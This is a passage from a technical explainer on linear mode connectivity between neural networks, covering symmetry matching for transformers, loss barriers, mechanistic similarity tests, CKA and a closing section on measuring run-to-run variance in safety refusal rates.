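1. Collect the weights of each model that read from or write to the residual stream into matrices R_A and R_B. Find the rotation O that minimizes ‖R_A − R_BO‖². If the singular value decomposition of R_BᵀR_A is UΣVᵀ, the answer is O = UVᵀ.
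2. Compare the heads of the two models by their query-key and value-output products, which don't depend on M and N, and pair them by solving an assignment problem.
3. Pair the feed-forward neurons by weight matching, taking the rotation into account.
4. Repeat these steps until the result settles, which took about five rounds for the vision transformers tested.

The second stage, learned matching, adjusts the rotation and the permutations by gradient descent:

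1. Apply the current transformations to model B.
2. Pick a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6 and mix A with the transformed B.
3. Compute the mixed network's loss on a batch of training data.
4. Change the transformations in the direction that lowers this loss, replace each with the nearest true rotation or permutation, and start again.

Gradient descent never touches the original weights, so B computes the same function throughout.

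The team trained small vision transformers from four seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also trained two six-layer language models in the style of GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of books. All the models started from scratch, so shared pretraining could not have put them in one basin. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

| Method | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style, BookCorpus |
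|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Rotating the residual stream removed the small barrier that otherwise remained for the vision transformers, but a clear barrier remained for the language models. Language-model losses are in nats, which are based on natural logarithms, so perplexity is e raised to the loss. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing between. A barrier of 0.41 nats multiplies perplexity by e^0.41, or about 1.5, whereas the barrier of 4.35 nats without matching multiplies it by about 77.

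Most of the reduction came from the first stage, which doesn't use the loss. Learned matching left the permutations essentially unchanged and mainly adjusted the rotation, mostly by angles under 45 degrees. After weight matching, the vision transformers reached a zero barrier within one or two epochs of learned matching, whereas without weight matching a barrier remained after 15 epochs.

The same approach can match models of different widths, because a narrow residual stream fits inside a wider one without changing the function the model computes. However, the loss between vision transformers of width 256 and 512 still rose noticeably near the smaller model.

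### Dual learned matching

Li and Shen extended the method to much larger models that other groups had already trained and released. Their main change is to transform both networks instead of only one:

1. Convert the normalization layers of both models to RMSNorm without gains.
2. Run weight matching and fix the order of the heads and feed-forward neurons. (Letting this order change during training did not alter any pairing.)
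3. Give each model its own adjustable rotation and scale for the residual stream and its own matrices M and N for every head.
4. Pick λ at random between 0 and 1, mix the two transformed models, and compute the loss on a batch of data.
5. Adjust the transformations of both models to lower that loss, and repeat from step 4.

They use a formula that can only produce rotations, so they don't have to correct the rotation after every step. The Cayley transform turns any matrix S with Sᵀ = −S into the rotation (I + S)(I − S)⁻¹. In two dimensions, S is determined by a single number s, and the result is a rotation by 2·arctan(s). Gradient descent can change s freely, and the result will still be a rotation.

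Transforming both models instead of one adds no new possibilities. If A's stream rotates by G_A and B's by G_B, rotating B alone by G_BG_Aᵀ produces mixed networks with the same functions, and Li and Shen prove the same for the other transformations. Yet transforming both lowered the barrier for Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, from 0.27 to 0.18, so the one-sided search had missed a better solution that was available to it.

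The next table gives the barriers for most of the pairs. The last column gives the factor by which the remaining barrier multiplies perplexity.

| Model pair | No matching | Weight matching | Dual learned matching | Perplexity factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (vision) | 6.57 | 6.50 | 0.82 | – |
| ViT-L (vision) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 | – |
| Pythia-14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 | 2.36 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 | 1.20 |
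| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 | 1.45 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 | 1.26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | – | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | 1.53 | 4.62 |

For Pythia-160M, the barrier of 6.28 nats before matching multiplies perplexity by more than 500. After matching, the factor is 1.20, which is a very large improvement, though the barrier is still not zero. For ViT-L, a barrier of 0.66 means that the typical probability given to the correct class falls by about half. The two original ViT-L models classify 85.8% and 83.0% of ImageNet images correctly, while the worst mixed network on the line classifies 69.4% correctly. Under Frankle and colleagues' margin of 2 percentage points, this pair would not count as connected.

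Matching changed the original models' perplexities on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, by less than 2%. If the transformations are symmetries, they should leave perplexity unchanged, and a difference this small could come from rounding.

Weight matching hardly lowered the barrier between these large models and sometimes raised it. Tran and colleagues had similar trouble with their own data-free method, which also searches for M and N. They re-initialized parts of a trained transformer, retrained only those parts with several seeds, and matched the resulting models. Re-initializing only the first attention layer gave connected models. When they re-initialized everything, they found connectivity only on small datasets, not on ImageNet or three language datasets including WikiText, even after trying many head orders and seeds. Data-free matching had already removed most of the barrier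 in Theus and colleagues' small models, whereas nearly all of the reduction in Li and Shen's large models comes from training on the loss.

### How independent the pairs were

The models in each of Li and Shen's pairs differ in training data as well as seed. In each vision pair, one model was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, while Li and Shen describe the other as trained on ImageNet alone. The Hugging Face models were each trained on 350 billion tokens, one from the Pile, a large mixed collection of English text, and the other from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

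The Pythia pairs come from two suites of models with identical architectures, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained for about 300 billion tokens each in *Pythia*. One suite used the Pile and the other used a copy without near-duplicates, so the two models in a pair saw much of the same text. They may also have started from the same weights. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a blog post, reports a cosine similarity of about 0.45 between the raw weights of an early release of the two 2.8-billion-weight models, whereas independent random weights would score close to 0. This is only a hint, because some weights take similar values in every run and Li and Shen did not test models of that size.

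Shared starting weights would matter because their influence can survive pretraining. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave one Pythia-160M model a preference for a particular animal and trained another on number sequences that the first had generated. The second model's preference exceeded that of every control model in 47% of runs when the two models had the same starting weights but different data orders, and in 16% when they had the same data order but different starting weights.

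The unmatched barriers also suggest that the Pythia pairs had more in common than the other pairs did. Halfway between the two Pythia-6.9B models, perplexity before matching was 558. For the Hugging Face and OLMo pairs, it was about 28,000 and 31,000, not far from the roughly 50,000 that uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the models also differ in architecture. But the Pythia results are weaker evidence about fully independent runs than the phrase "independently trained" suggests.

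### The higher barrier for OLMo

After matching, the barrier between OLMo-7B and OLMo-7B-Twin-2T is more than eight times that of Pythia-6.9B, a model of about the same size. Li and Shen conclude that size alone doesn't determine connectivity. They suggest training data, initialization and the course of optimization as possible factors, but did not test any of them separately. They also note that some architectures have fewer symmetries that matching can use.

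Different training data can't be the whole explanation, because the Hugging Face pair trained on two different collections and still reached 0.55. The search may have been less thorough. Both 7-billion-weight pairs had 20,000 steps of matching, compared with 50,000 for the smaller Pythia models, and OLMo had the lowest learning rate of all the language models. Li and Shen also don't list the rescaling of gated layers among the transformations their algorithm learns. This doesn't affect Pythia, whose feed-forward layers have no gates, but it may matter for Llama-style models. The figure of 1.53 therefore doesn't show that the two OLMo models lie in separate basins. Tran and colleagues note that, as with permutations, there is generally no way to certify that a matching is the best one.

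### What a low barrier after learned matching proves

A low barrier after learned matching proves that, after some exact symmetry transformation, a straight line of low loss connects the two networks on the data tested. This holds even though the search used the loss, because anyone can check the line once the transformation is known. It is harder to conclude from such a line that the networks share a solution.

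Li and Shen overstate their results when they describe large models as "symmetry-related representations". The two Pythia-160M models have perplexities of about 71 and 64 on WikiText, so no symmetry turns one into the other.

The search also has many free parameters. In Pythia-160M, a rotation of the 768-dimensional residual stream has 294,528, and the matrices N for the model's 144 heads add another 589,824. Gradient descent therefore adjusts nearly 900,000 parameters to lower the loss of the mixed networks, as many as some fine-tuning adapters have, before counting any changes to queries and keys. These transformations can change what every network between the original models does while leaving the originals' behavior the same.

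The perplexities along the line show signs of this. Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText and measured the barriers on its test set. For the two Pythia-6.9B models, perplexity is about 13 at the ends of the line, falls to about 9.8 a tenth of the way in from either end, and rises to 15.7 in the middle. Before matching, the same step raised perplexity. A gain this large is hard to explain as the usual benefit of averaging two good models. More likely, the transformations learned to mix the weights in a way that suits WikiText.

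The hump for Pythia-6.9B is about 0.48 nats when measured from these low points, as in the study of data shifts, instead of 0.18 when measured from the ends. A rise of 0.48 nats multiplies perplexity by 1.6. For Pythia-160M, the hump measured from the low points is about 0.58 nats.

Li and Shen's tests of mixed models on PIQA and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, SciQ and ARC-Easy, give clearer reason for caution. The table shows the accuracies for Pythia-1B.

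| Model | PIQA | SciQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.7% |
| Mixed, no matching | 54.4% | 35.5% | 29.1% |
| Mixed, dual learned matching | 56.4% | 64.4% | 37.2% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Matching reduced the WikiText barrier by 95% but recovered only about an eighth of the lost accuracy on PIQA and about three fifths on SciQ. Li and Shen describe this as a limitation of their setup, which used only hundreds of millions of tokens for matching, and expect more training to help. They may be right, but so far the mixed models predict Wikipedia text well and have lost much of what the original models could do.

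Model stitching has a similar problem. Stitching connects the first half of one network to the second half of another through a small trainable map, and researchers have taken good accuracy as a sign that the two networks represent information similarly. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested maps trained on the task loss. A sound measure should rate every layer as most similar to itself, but in small vision transformers the loss-trained maps did so only 24% of the time. Maps fitted directly to reproduce the internal signals did so every time. The loss-trained maps had produced unusual signals that happened to lead the second half to the right answers. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers. Learned matching is more restricted than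 stitching because it can't alter either original function, but it shares the weakness of measuring similarity by a loss it was trained to lower.

The failures are evidence that the method can't connect arbitrary networks. Learned matching without a good starting point left a barrier between Theus and colleagues' vision transformers, and the OLMo barrier stayed high. So a low barrier probably reflects something the two networks share, though nobody has yet measured how much they need to share.

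### Controls that would strengthen the inference

The easiest improvement would be to measure the barrier on a different kind of text. Both teams tested on data that was not used for the matching but came from the same dataset. Held-out text from the Pile, which is much more varied than Wikipedia, would be a natural choice for the Pythia models. If the barrier is low there too, the transformations have not merely adapted to one source.

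Ability tests should cover several points on the line between the original models and include those models' scores for comparison. Li and Shen ran such tests only for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, and Theus and colleagues reported only losses for their language models.

Comparing barriers between models with different starting weights to barriers between models with the same starting weights would show how much of the Pythia result depends on a common start. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes nine more pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with new seeds for both the starting weights and the composition of the batches. Tang and colleagues used versions of Pythia-160M that share starting weights but not data order. Neither Theus and colleagues nor Li and Shen tested these models.

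A negative control would be to run the same search, with the same data and number of steps, between a trained model and one trained on scrambled text. This would show how low the search can make the barrier when the models have little to match. The scrambled model's own loss would be high, so the comparison should use the loss of the mixed networks as well as the barrier. If the search produced good mixed networks even for this pair, a low barrier between two normal models would be little evidence that they share a solution. Neither paper reports such a test.

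The most informative control for judging whether two networks share a solution would be a pair that perform equally well on the same training images but are known to use different mechanisms. If learned matching removed the barrier between them, a low barrier could not be evidence of a shared mechanism. Neither team has tried this with learned matching. Stitching has already failed the corresponding test, since Smith and colleagues were able to stitch together models with very different biases. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such misleading results to the standard method, which ignores the changes to an input that each model disregards.

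## Checking whether connected networks work the same way

A loss barrier between two networks suggests, but does not prove, that they use different mechanisms. Experiments on fine-tuned language models and on specially prepared images give this inference some support. The absence of a barrier does not imply that the networks share a mechanism, and even a model with two weights provides a counterexample.

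### Barriers between fine-tuned BERT models

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) compared 100 copies of BERT that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on MNLI. The copies came from the same base model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer. In MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second. For example, "The dog scared the cat" entails "The cat was scared by the dog", but not "The dog was scared by the cat".

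A model can score well on MNLI with a shortcut, such as answering "entailed" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. HANS is a diagnostic set of sentence pairs on which such shortcuts fail. The main comparison used the HANS pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but is not entailed by it. A model that always used the word-overlap shortcut would score 0% on these pairs, and random guessing would score 50%.

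To group the models, the team defined the convexity gap. Write θ(λ) = λθ_A + (1−λ)θ_B for the mixed network at fraction λ. The convexity gap is the largest loss barrier on any part of the line between A and B:

CG(A, B) = max over γ and β between 0 and 1 of barrier(θ(γ), θ(β)).

Suppose the loss is 0.50 at both ends of a line, 0.40 a quarter of the way in from each end and 0.48 in the middle. The loss never rises above its value at the ends, so the ordinary barrier is zero. But it rises by 0.08 between the two low points, so the convexity gap is 0.08. The gap can't be smaller than the barrier, because the whole line is one of the segments it covers, and it is zero only if the loss is convex along the line.

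Juneja and colleagues computed the gap for every pair of models, using 512 validation examples and steps of one tenth along each line. They then applied spectral clustering, which groups items that are close on a given distance measure. The MNLI models fell into clusters of 88 and 12. They repeated the procedure with 100 models fine-tuned on QQP, which involves spotting duplicate questions, and 48 fine-tuned on CoLA, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical. PAWS-QQP is a diagnostic set for QQP in which reordering the words can change the meaning.

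| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS, word overlap | Accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | QQP | F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP | F1 score | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | CoLA, same sources | Correlation with labels | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | CoLA, new sources | Correlation with labels | 0.537 | 0.576 |

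On MNLI, the clusters differ by half a percentage point on ordinary data and by 20 points on HANS. Models in the smaller cluster seem to treat sentences as unordered bags of words. They do better on HANS pairs that target a different shortcut based on recognizing phrases, presumably because they don't recognize phrases well enough to use it. Models in the larger cluster are more sensitive to syntax and generalize better, but they still give the wrong answer on 70% of the word-overlap pairs.

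The other two tasks add less evidence. The QQP clusters differ by only 0.012 on the diagnostic set, and ordinary QQP scores separate them more clearly. The smaller CoLA cluster contains only one model.

Even on MNLI, the clusters might partly reflect the models' general quality. The clusters' mean accuracies differ by 1.9 of the larger cluster's standard deviations on HANS and by 2.5 on MNLI. Juneja and colleagues instead base their argument on the smaller cluster's best model, which is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on HANS and 1.0 below it on MNLI. Their result for the phrase shortcut is better evidence for different strategies, because models that avoid that shortcut tend to have lower MNLI accuracy.

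The convexity gap predicted HANS accuracy better than the ordinary barrier, and much better than the sharpness of the loss around each model. But the distance between the models' weights also strongly predicted HANS accuracy, so the basins may matter mainly because they keep models far apart. Matching the neurons within each attention head did not reorder any of them, which may only reflect the models' common starting point.

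The pattern also depends on the base model and the fine-tuning recipe. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size but formed no clear clusters, so a barrier between two of them doesn't identify two strategies the way it does for BERT. Training the classification layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model shrank the gaps between BERT models and removed most of the clustering. A large barrier between two fine-tuned language models is a good reason to run diagnostic tests, but it can't replace them.

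### Networks built to use different mechanisms

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, controlled the mechanisms directly. They start from a list of changes to the input, such as replacing the background of a photograph. A network is invariant to a change if that change doesn't raise its average loss. If I(θ) is the set of changes on the list to which network θ is invariant, two networks are mechanistically similar when

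I(θ_A) = I(θ_B).

Whether two networks count as similar depends on which changes are on the list. Two classifiers may both be unaffected by changes to the background and still respond differently to a change of texture that isn't on the list. The definition also doesn't account for how strongly a network responds. If changing the background lowers one network's accuracy by 5 percentage points and another's by 40, neither is invariant, so they count as similar on that change. It is therefore better to report the size of each drop than only whether there was one.

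For their main experiment, the team added a three-by-three-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, with its position indicating the class. Networks tend to learn the easiest feature that predicts the class, so ResNet-18 networks trained on these images relied on the box, while those trained on the original images ignored it. The team used four versions of the test images to distinguish the two mechanisms.

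| Test images | Network that relies on the box | Network that relies on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Box in the position for the class | Accurate | Accurate |
| No box | Much less accurate | Accurate |
| Box in a random position | Much less accurate | Accurate |
| Box kept, picture replaced by one of another class | Still gives the class the box indicates | Rarely gives the class the box indicates |

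No straight path of high accuracy connected the two kinds of network, even after activation matching, but curved paths with one bend did. These paths stayed flat only on the kind of data used to find them, and accuracy changed along them on the altered images. Results were similar for VGG-13 networks and for two other datasets with artificial cues. The flat curves confirm that a curved path between two networks doesn't show whether they use the same mechanism.

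A second experiment fine-tuned box-reliant networks on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one stopped relying on the box. Both changes also occurred at small learning rates if every original training image had a box, because the original network had learned nothing reusable about the rest of the picture.

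The team also used this observation to design a training method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). It trains the network on 2,500 clean images while raising the loss along the line between the new network and the original. Another loss term brings the internal features for images with and without boxes closer together. The table gives accuracies for CIFAR-10 networks whose original training data had boxes in 60% of the images. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the class the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10% or less.

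| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in a random position | Box kept, picture replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| CBFT without the barrier term | 75.8% | 69.3% | 24.4% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network classifies clean images well but still relies on the box whenever there is one. On CIFAR-10, adding the barrier term to the feature term improves results modestly. On CIFAR-100 the barrier term is essential, because accuracy with a randomized cue was 36.4% with it and 17.5% without it. But a barrier doesn't determine which mechanism replaces the old one. On a third dataset, with the barrier term but not the feature term, accuracy was 74.2% without a cue and only 40.4% with the correct cue, because the network had learned to go against the cue instead of ignoring it.

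### Testing the claim that a barrier means different mechanisms

From these results, Lubana and colleagues propose that if two trained networks can't be linearly connected, even after accounting for symmetries, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. Their abstract presents this as shown, but the body of the paper calls it a conjecture, as does *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

The box experiment starts with networks known to have different mechanisms and finds a barrier, so it doesn't test the conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms. The fine-tuning experiments are more relevant, because the networks separated by a barrier did respond differently to the altered images. But these experiments cover only a few artificial cues, and one network in each pair had been trained specifically on images without the cue. CBFT adds some support, but a network could in principle satisfy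 its barrier term just by swapping neurons, as in the two |x| networks from the first section.

The paper's theorem also goes in the opposite direction, from different mechanisms to a barrier. It concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons whose outputs are simply averaged. Along a straight line between two such networks, each neuron's output for a given input is a convex function of λ. An average of convex functions can be constant only if each function is linear, which means that no neuron switches on or off. Networks with zero loss are therefore linearly connected only if corresponding neurons are active on the same inputs. Lubana and colleagues argue that features of different complexity require different patterns of active neurons, so networks that rely on such features have a barrier between them under every permutation. Proving the conjecture would require showing that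 networks with the same mechanism always have matching patterns. In simulations, two networks trained on the same complex feature did become connected after a permutation, which is consistent with the conjecture but only a small test.

Two networks with the same mechanism and a barrier between them that no symmetry removes would be a counterexample to the conjecture. Ainsworth and colleagues built two small classifiers by hand that come close. The two give the same answer however the input is changed, and no reordering of their hidden units removes the barrier. The only reason they don't refute the conjecture is that it concerns networks produced by training.

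Some results from ordinary training are also hard to reconcile with the conjecture. Lubana and colleagues assume that gradient descent favors the simplest predictive feature, so two runs on the same data should have the same mechanism. According to the conjecture, matching should then be able to remove the barrier between them. But Kiss and colleagues still measured large barriers between ResNet-20 networks of standard width after matching. The runs may differ in ways that nobody has tested, the search may have missed a good permutation, or the conjecture may fail for narrow networks. Barriers drop sharply for wider networks trained on the same images, so it is hard to attribute all of the barrier to differences in mechanism.

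The result also depends on which symmetries the comparison includes. Lubana and colleagues match only permutations, leaving out rescaling because SGD reaches only a tiny fraction of the solutions that rescaling can produce. Matching permutations may be enough for image classifiers, but in transformers, rotations of the residual stream can also account for part of a barrier. A barrier is evidence of different mechanisms only once these other explanations are unlikely.

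### Different mechanisms on a flat line

The second inference fails in a model that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the two inputs are equal in every training example, x₁ = x₂ = s, and the correct output is s. The weights (1, 0) fit the data perfectly by using only the first input, and (0, 1) fit it by using only the second. The model at fraction λ between them has weights (λ, 1−λ) and outputs

λs + (1−λ)s = s.

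The loss is zero along the whole line, so both the barrier and the convexity gap are zero. But on the input (1, 0), the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The first is invariant to changes in x₂ and the second to changes in x₁, so their mechanisms differ under Lubana and colleagues' definition.

Gradient descent can reach both solutions. The two inputs are always equal, so the two weights always receive the same gradient, and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. A run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) ends at (1, 0), and one that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1). Weight decay would gradually shrink the difference and bring both runs to about (0.5, 0.5). Runs that start with very small weights would also end near that point. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that linear models are an exception to the pattern they found, but consider such cases impractical because training tends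 to pick up all equally simple features at once. That is plausible for some training recipes, but it is an assumption that measuring the barrier doesn't test.

Fine-tuned language models in the same basin also behave differently, although sharing a basin narrows the range of likely behavior. HANS accuracy within the larger MNLI cluster had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points around a mean of 30.1%. Juneja and colleagues also found that HANS loss fell considerably in the middle of the lines between models that rely on word overlap, so behavior changed even within one basin.

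### Measuring barriers on altered data

One check is to measure the barrier again on inputs that distinguish the possible mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically connected along a path if, on every altered dataset in the list, both networks have low loss and there is no barrier between them. Both networks must have low loss because the barrier on new data can be zero even when one network fails there, as in the |x| example with the added constant. For the two-weight model, no dataset could produce a barrier, because the squared error of a linear model is convex in its weights.

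Real networks can show the same pattern. On the line between two BERT models from different clusters, the MNLI loss peaked in the middle but the HANS loss did not. A researcher who measured only the HANS barrier would have missed the difference between the models, even though they differ most on HANS.

If several features could plausibly support the same prediction, the tests should include combinations of changes as well as single ones. For example, suppose three features all indicate the class and the network takes a majority vote. Changing any one of them leaves the answer intact, but changing two at once can reverse it. Lubana and colleagues state that a network invariant to each of two changes is also invariant to both together, in which case testing the changes one at a time would be enough. However, their proof assumes that the invariance holds on every possible input, including ones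 that the other change has already altered, and a check on a dataset doesn't establish that.

### Comparing internal features

Networks can also be compared by the signals inside them, known as features. Zhou and colleagues found that two linearly connected networks usually have a stronger property, layerwise linear feature connectivity. If f_ℓ(θ) denotes the features of layer ℓ for a given input, the property requires that for every layer and every λ there is a positive number c with

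c · f_ℓ(λθ_A + (1−λ)θ_B) = λf_ℓ(θ_A) + (1−λ)f_ℓ(θ_B).

In words, mixing the weights has the same effect as mixing the features, up to a change of scale. To test this, the team compared the features from the mixed weights with the mixed features on each test image. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They did this a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the line between two networks, both for pairs that had split from a common checkpoint and for pairs with matched neurons. The similarity was close to 1 in nearly all layers for these pairs, but much lower for pairs that were not linearly connected.

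The property explains why averaging works. If both networks classify an image correctly, each gives its highest output to the correct class, and so does any mixture of the two outputs. The mixed network can therefore misclassify only images that at least one of the original networks misclassifies. If each has an error rate of at most ε, the mixed network's error rate is at most 2ε.

However, the equation doesn't require the two networks' features to be alike. The team measured that similarity separately and found it clearly below 1. The two-weight model satisfies the equation on every input, including (1, 0), where the two networks output 1 and 0 and the mixed model outputs λ, exactly the mixture of the two. Layerwise connectivity is good evidence that two networks can be merged on the data tested, but not that they rely on the same features of the input.

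A more direct comparison is CKA, short for centered kernel alignment. Run the same n inputs through both networks and record a layer's responses in tables X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Subtract each column's mean. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if the responses are uncorrelated and 1 if one table is a rotated and rescaled version of the other. Reordering neurons doesn't affect it, so it needs no matching.

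The CKA between two networks depends on the inputs used to compute it. For the two-weight models, each with a single output, CKA is the squared correlation between the outputs. It is 1 on the training data, where the outputs are always equal, and 0 on data where x₁ and x₂ vary independently. Computing CKA only on data like the training data can therefore miss differences in how networks use their inputs.

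A similarity score also needs a baseline, such as the score between networks that differ only in their random seed. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares small networks trained with different learning rules. In the first hidden layer, CKA was 0.69 between a network trained with the reference rule and one trained with a modified rule, and 0.57 between networks trained with the reference rule from different seeds. Changing the rule therefore altered the features less than changing only the seed did, which the 0.69 alone would not show.

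### The same algorithm in different parts

The networks in that study learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers a and b and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. It is the task for which researchers have compared the internal algorithms of separate runs in most detail. The networks represent numbers as positions on circles. For each candidate answer c, the output is roughly a sum of terms

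cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

over a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. If c is the right answer, every term equals 1. With p = 31 and only k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.98, so it is hard to tell from the right one. With the frequencies 1, 5 and 12, the right answer scores 3 and the same wrong answer about 0.75.

A network can solve the task with many different sets of frequencies, and the seed affects which ones it uses. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) finds the same general algorithm in all five runs of a small transformer, but with different numbers of key frequencies. The training method also affects how many frequencies a network relies on. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained with Adam needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy, compared with 9.3 under a learning rule called DFC.

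Whether two such networks use the same algorithm depends on how abstractly the algorithm is described. Earlier work identified two apparently different circuits for modular addition, called the Clock and the Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks can share a more abstract algorithm even when their low-level circuits differ. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares 100 seeds for each of several models and derives the Pizza's internal representation as a linear projection of a torus-shaped representation. It concludes that networks trained on this task tend to produce outputs with a common geometric structure.

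These results come from analyzing circuits rather than measuring barriers, but the same task would allow an unusually clean test of the conjecture. With p = 31 there are only 961 possible inputs. Two networks that are correct on all of them respond identically to every change of input, so their mechanisms are the same by definition. If they use different frequencies, there may be no permutation that matches their neurons. A barrier that remained after a thorough search for a permutation would then be evidence against the conjecture, this time from networks produced by ordinary training. The barrier would also reflect how the networks compute their answers rather than which features of the input they use.

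Language models show a similar mixture of shared organization and different parts. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four seeds of a transformer with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads. For each head and each token in a text, they estimated a susceptibility, which measures how strongly the loss on that token varies together with the overall loss under small random changes to the weights. A negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it works against that prediction. This gives each token a profile of 16 numbers, one per head. The team then used UMAP to draw a map that places tokens with similar profiles close together.

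The maps for the four seeds looked very similar. Word endings, repeated phrases and other kinds of tokens appeared in similar places, and every map had a separate region for long runs of spaces. But the attention heads that produced this organization differed between seeds. Induction heads continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, with help from previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Earlier work had located both kinds in all four models.

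| Seed | Previous-token heads in layer 0 | Induction heads in layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Reordering heads could pair the induction heads of seeds 1 and 4, but not those of seeds 1 and 2, because one of those two models has two induction heads and the other has one. Matching heads one to one would leave a difference between these two models even if they handle repeated phrases equally well.

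The comparison is limited evidence of a common mechanism. It relies largely on how the maps look, and UMAP can distort large distances. Wang and colleagues examined only the first seed closely, and the region for spaces developed differently in seeds 3 and 4. The models are also tiny by current standards. The results support looking for the same functions in a second run, but not assuming that they will be in the same heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the more general point that an explanation of one model's internals doesn't by itself establish that independently trained models work the same way.

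### A checklist for comparing two networks

1. **Choose the changes to the input before measuring anything.** Include the features that each network might be using as a shortcut, and combinations of features that could substitute for one another.
2. **Compare the two networks' losses and predictions**, first on ordinary test data and then on each altered dataset. Train several more runs with the same recipe, if possible, to learn how much a change of seed alone matters. A clear difference in how the two networks respond to a change is direct evidence of different mechanisms, whatever the barrier turns out to be.
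3. **Measure the whole loss curve on the straight line.** Report the barrier, the convexity gap and the losses at both ends.
4. **If there is a barrier, look for other causes.** Match the neurons, include rotations for transformers, correct for variance collapse and run the controls for a failed search. Treat any barrier that remains as a reason for more behavioral tests.
5. **If there is no barrier, repeat the measurement on the altered datasets.** A flat line counts in favor of a shared mechanism only if the losses at both ends are also low.
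6. **Compare internal features with CKA on ordinary and altered inputs**, and judge the scores against those between other seeds. Use layerwise connectivity to decide whether averaging is likely to work.
7. **If the internal algorithm matters, find the relevant circuit in each network separately.** Switch off the components that seem responsible and check that the predicted behavior disappears in both.
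8. **Limit the conclusion to the changes tested.** "Both networks ignore the background and the box" is a result that others can check and extend, while "both networks found the same solution" is not.

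## Measuring how far safety behavior varies between runs

Developers usually run safety tests on a single trained model. If that model refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests, the figure may reflect the training data, the safety tuning or chance events in that training run. To separate these causes, developers need several runs that differ at the stage they want to study. If two models fine-tuned from the same base model behave alike, a second pretraining run could still lead to different behavior.

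### A nested design

A nested design varies one stage of training inside another:

1. Pretrain several base models on the same data with different seeds.
2. Post-train each base model several times in the same way, changing only the post-training seed.
3. Give every model the same prompts and sample several responses to each.
4. Label all the responses with the same judge, and compute the share of non-refusals for each model and prompt.

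Suppose the design has a pretraining runs, b post-training seeds on each, and n responses per prompt. Let V_pre be the variance between pretraining runs, V_post the variance between post-training seeds on one base model, and V_sample the variance from drawing one set of responses. The variance of the overall average is then

V_pre/a + V_post/(ab) + V_sample/(abn).

Collecting more responses from each model shrinks only the last term. A million responses from one model would give a very precise figure for that model but no information about the next run.

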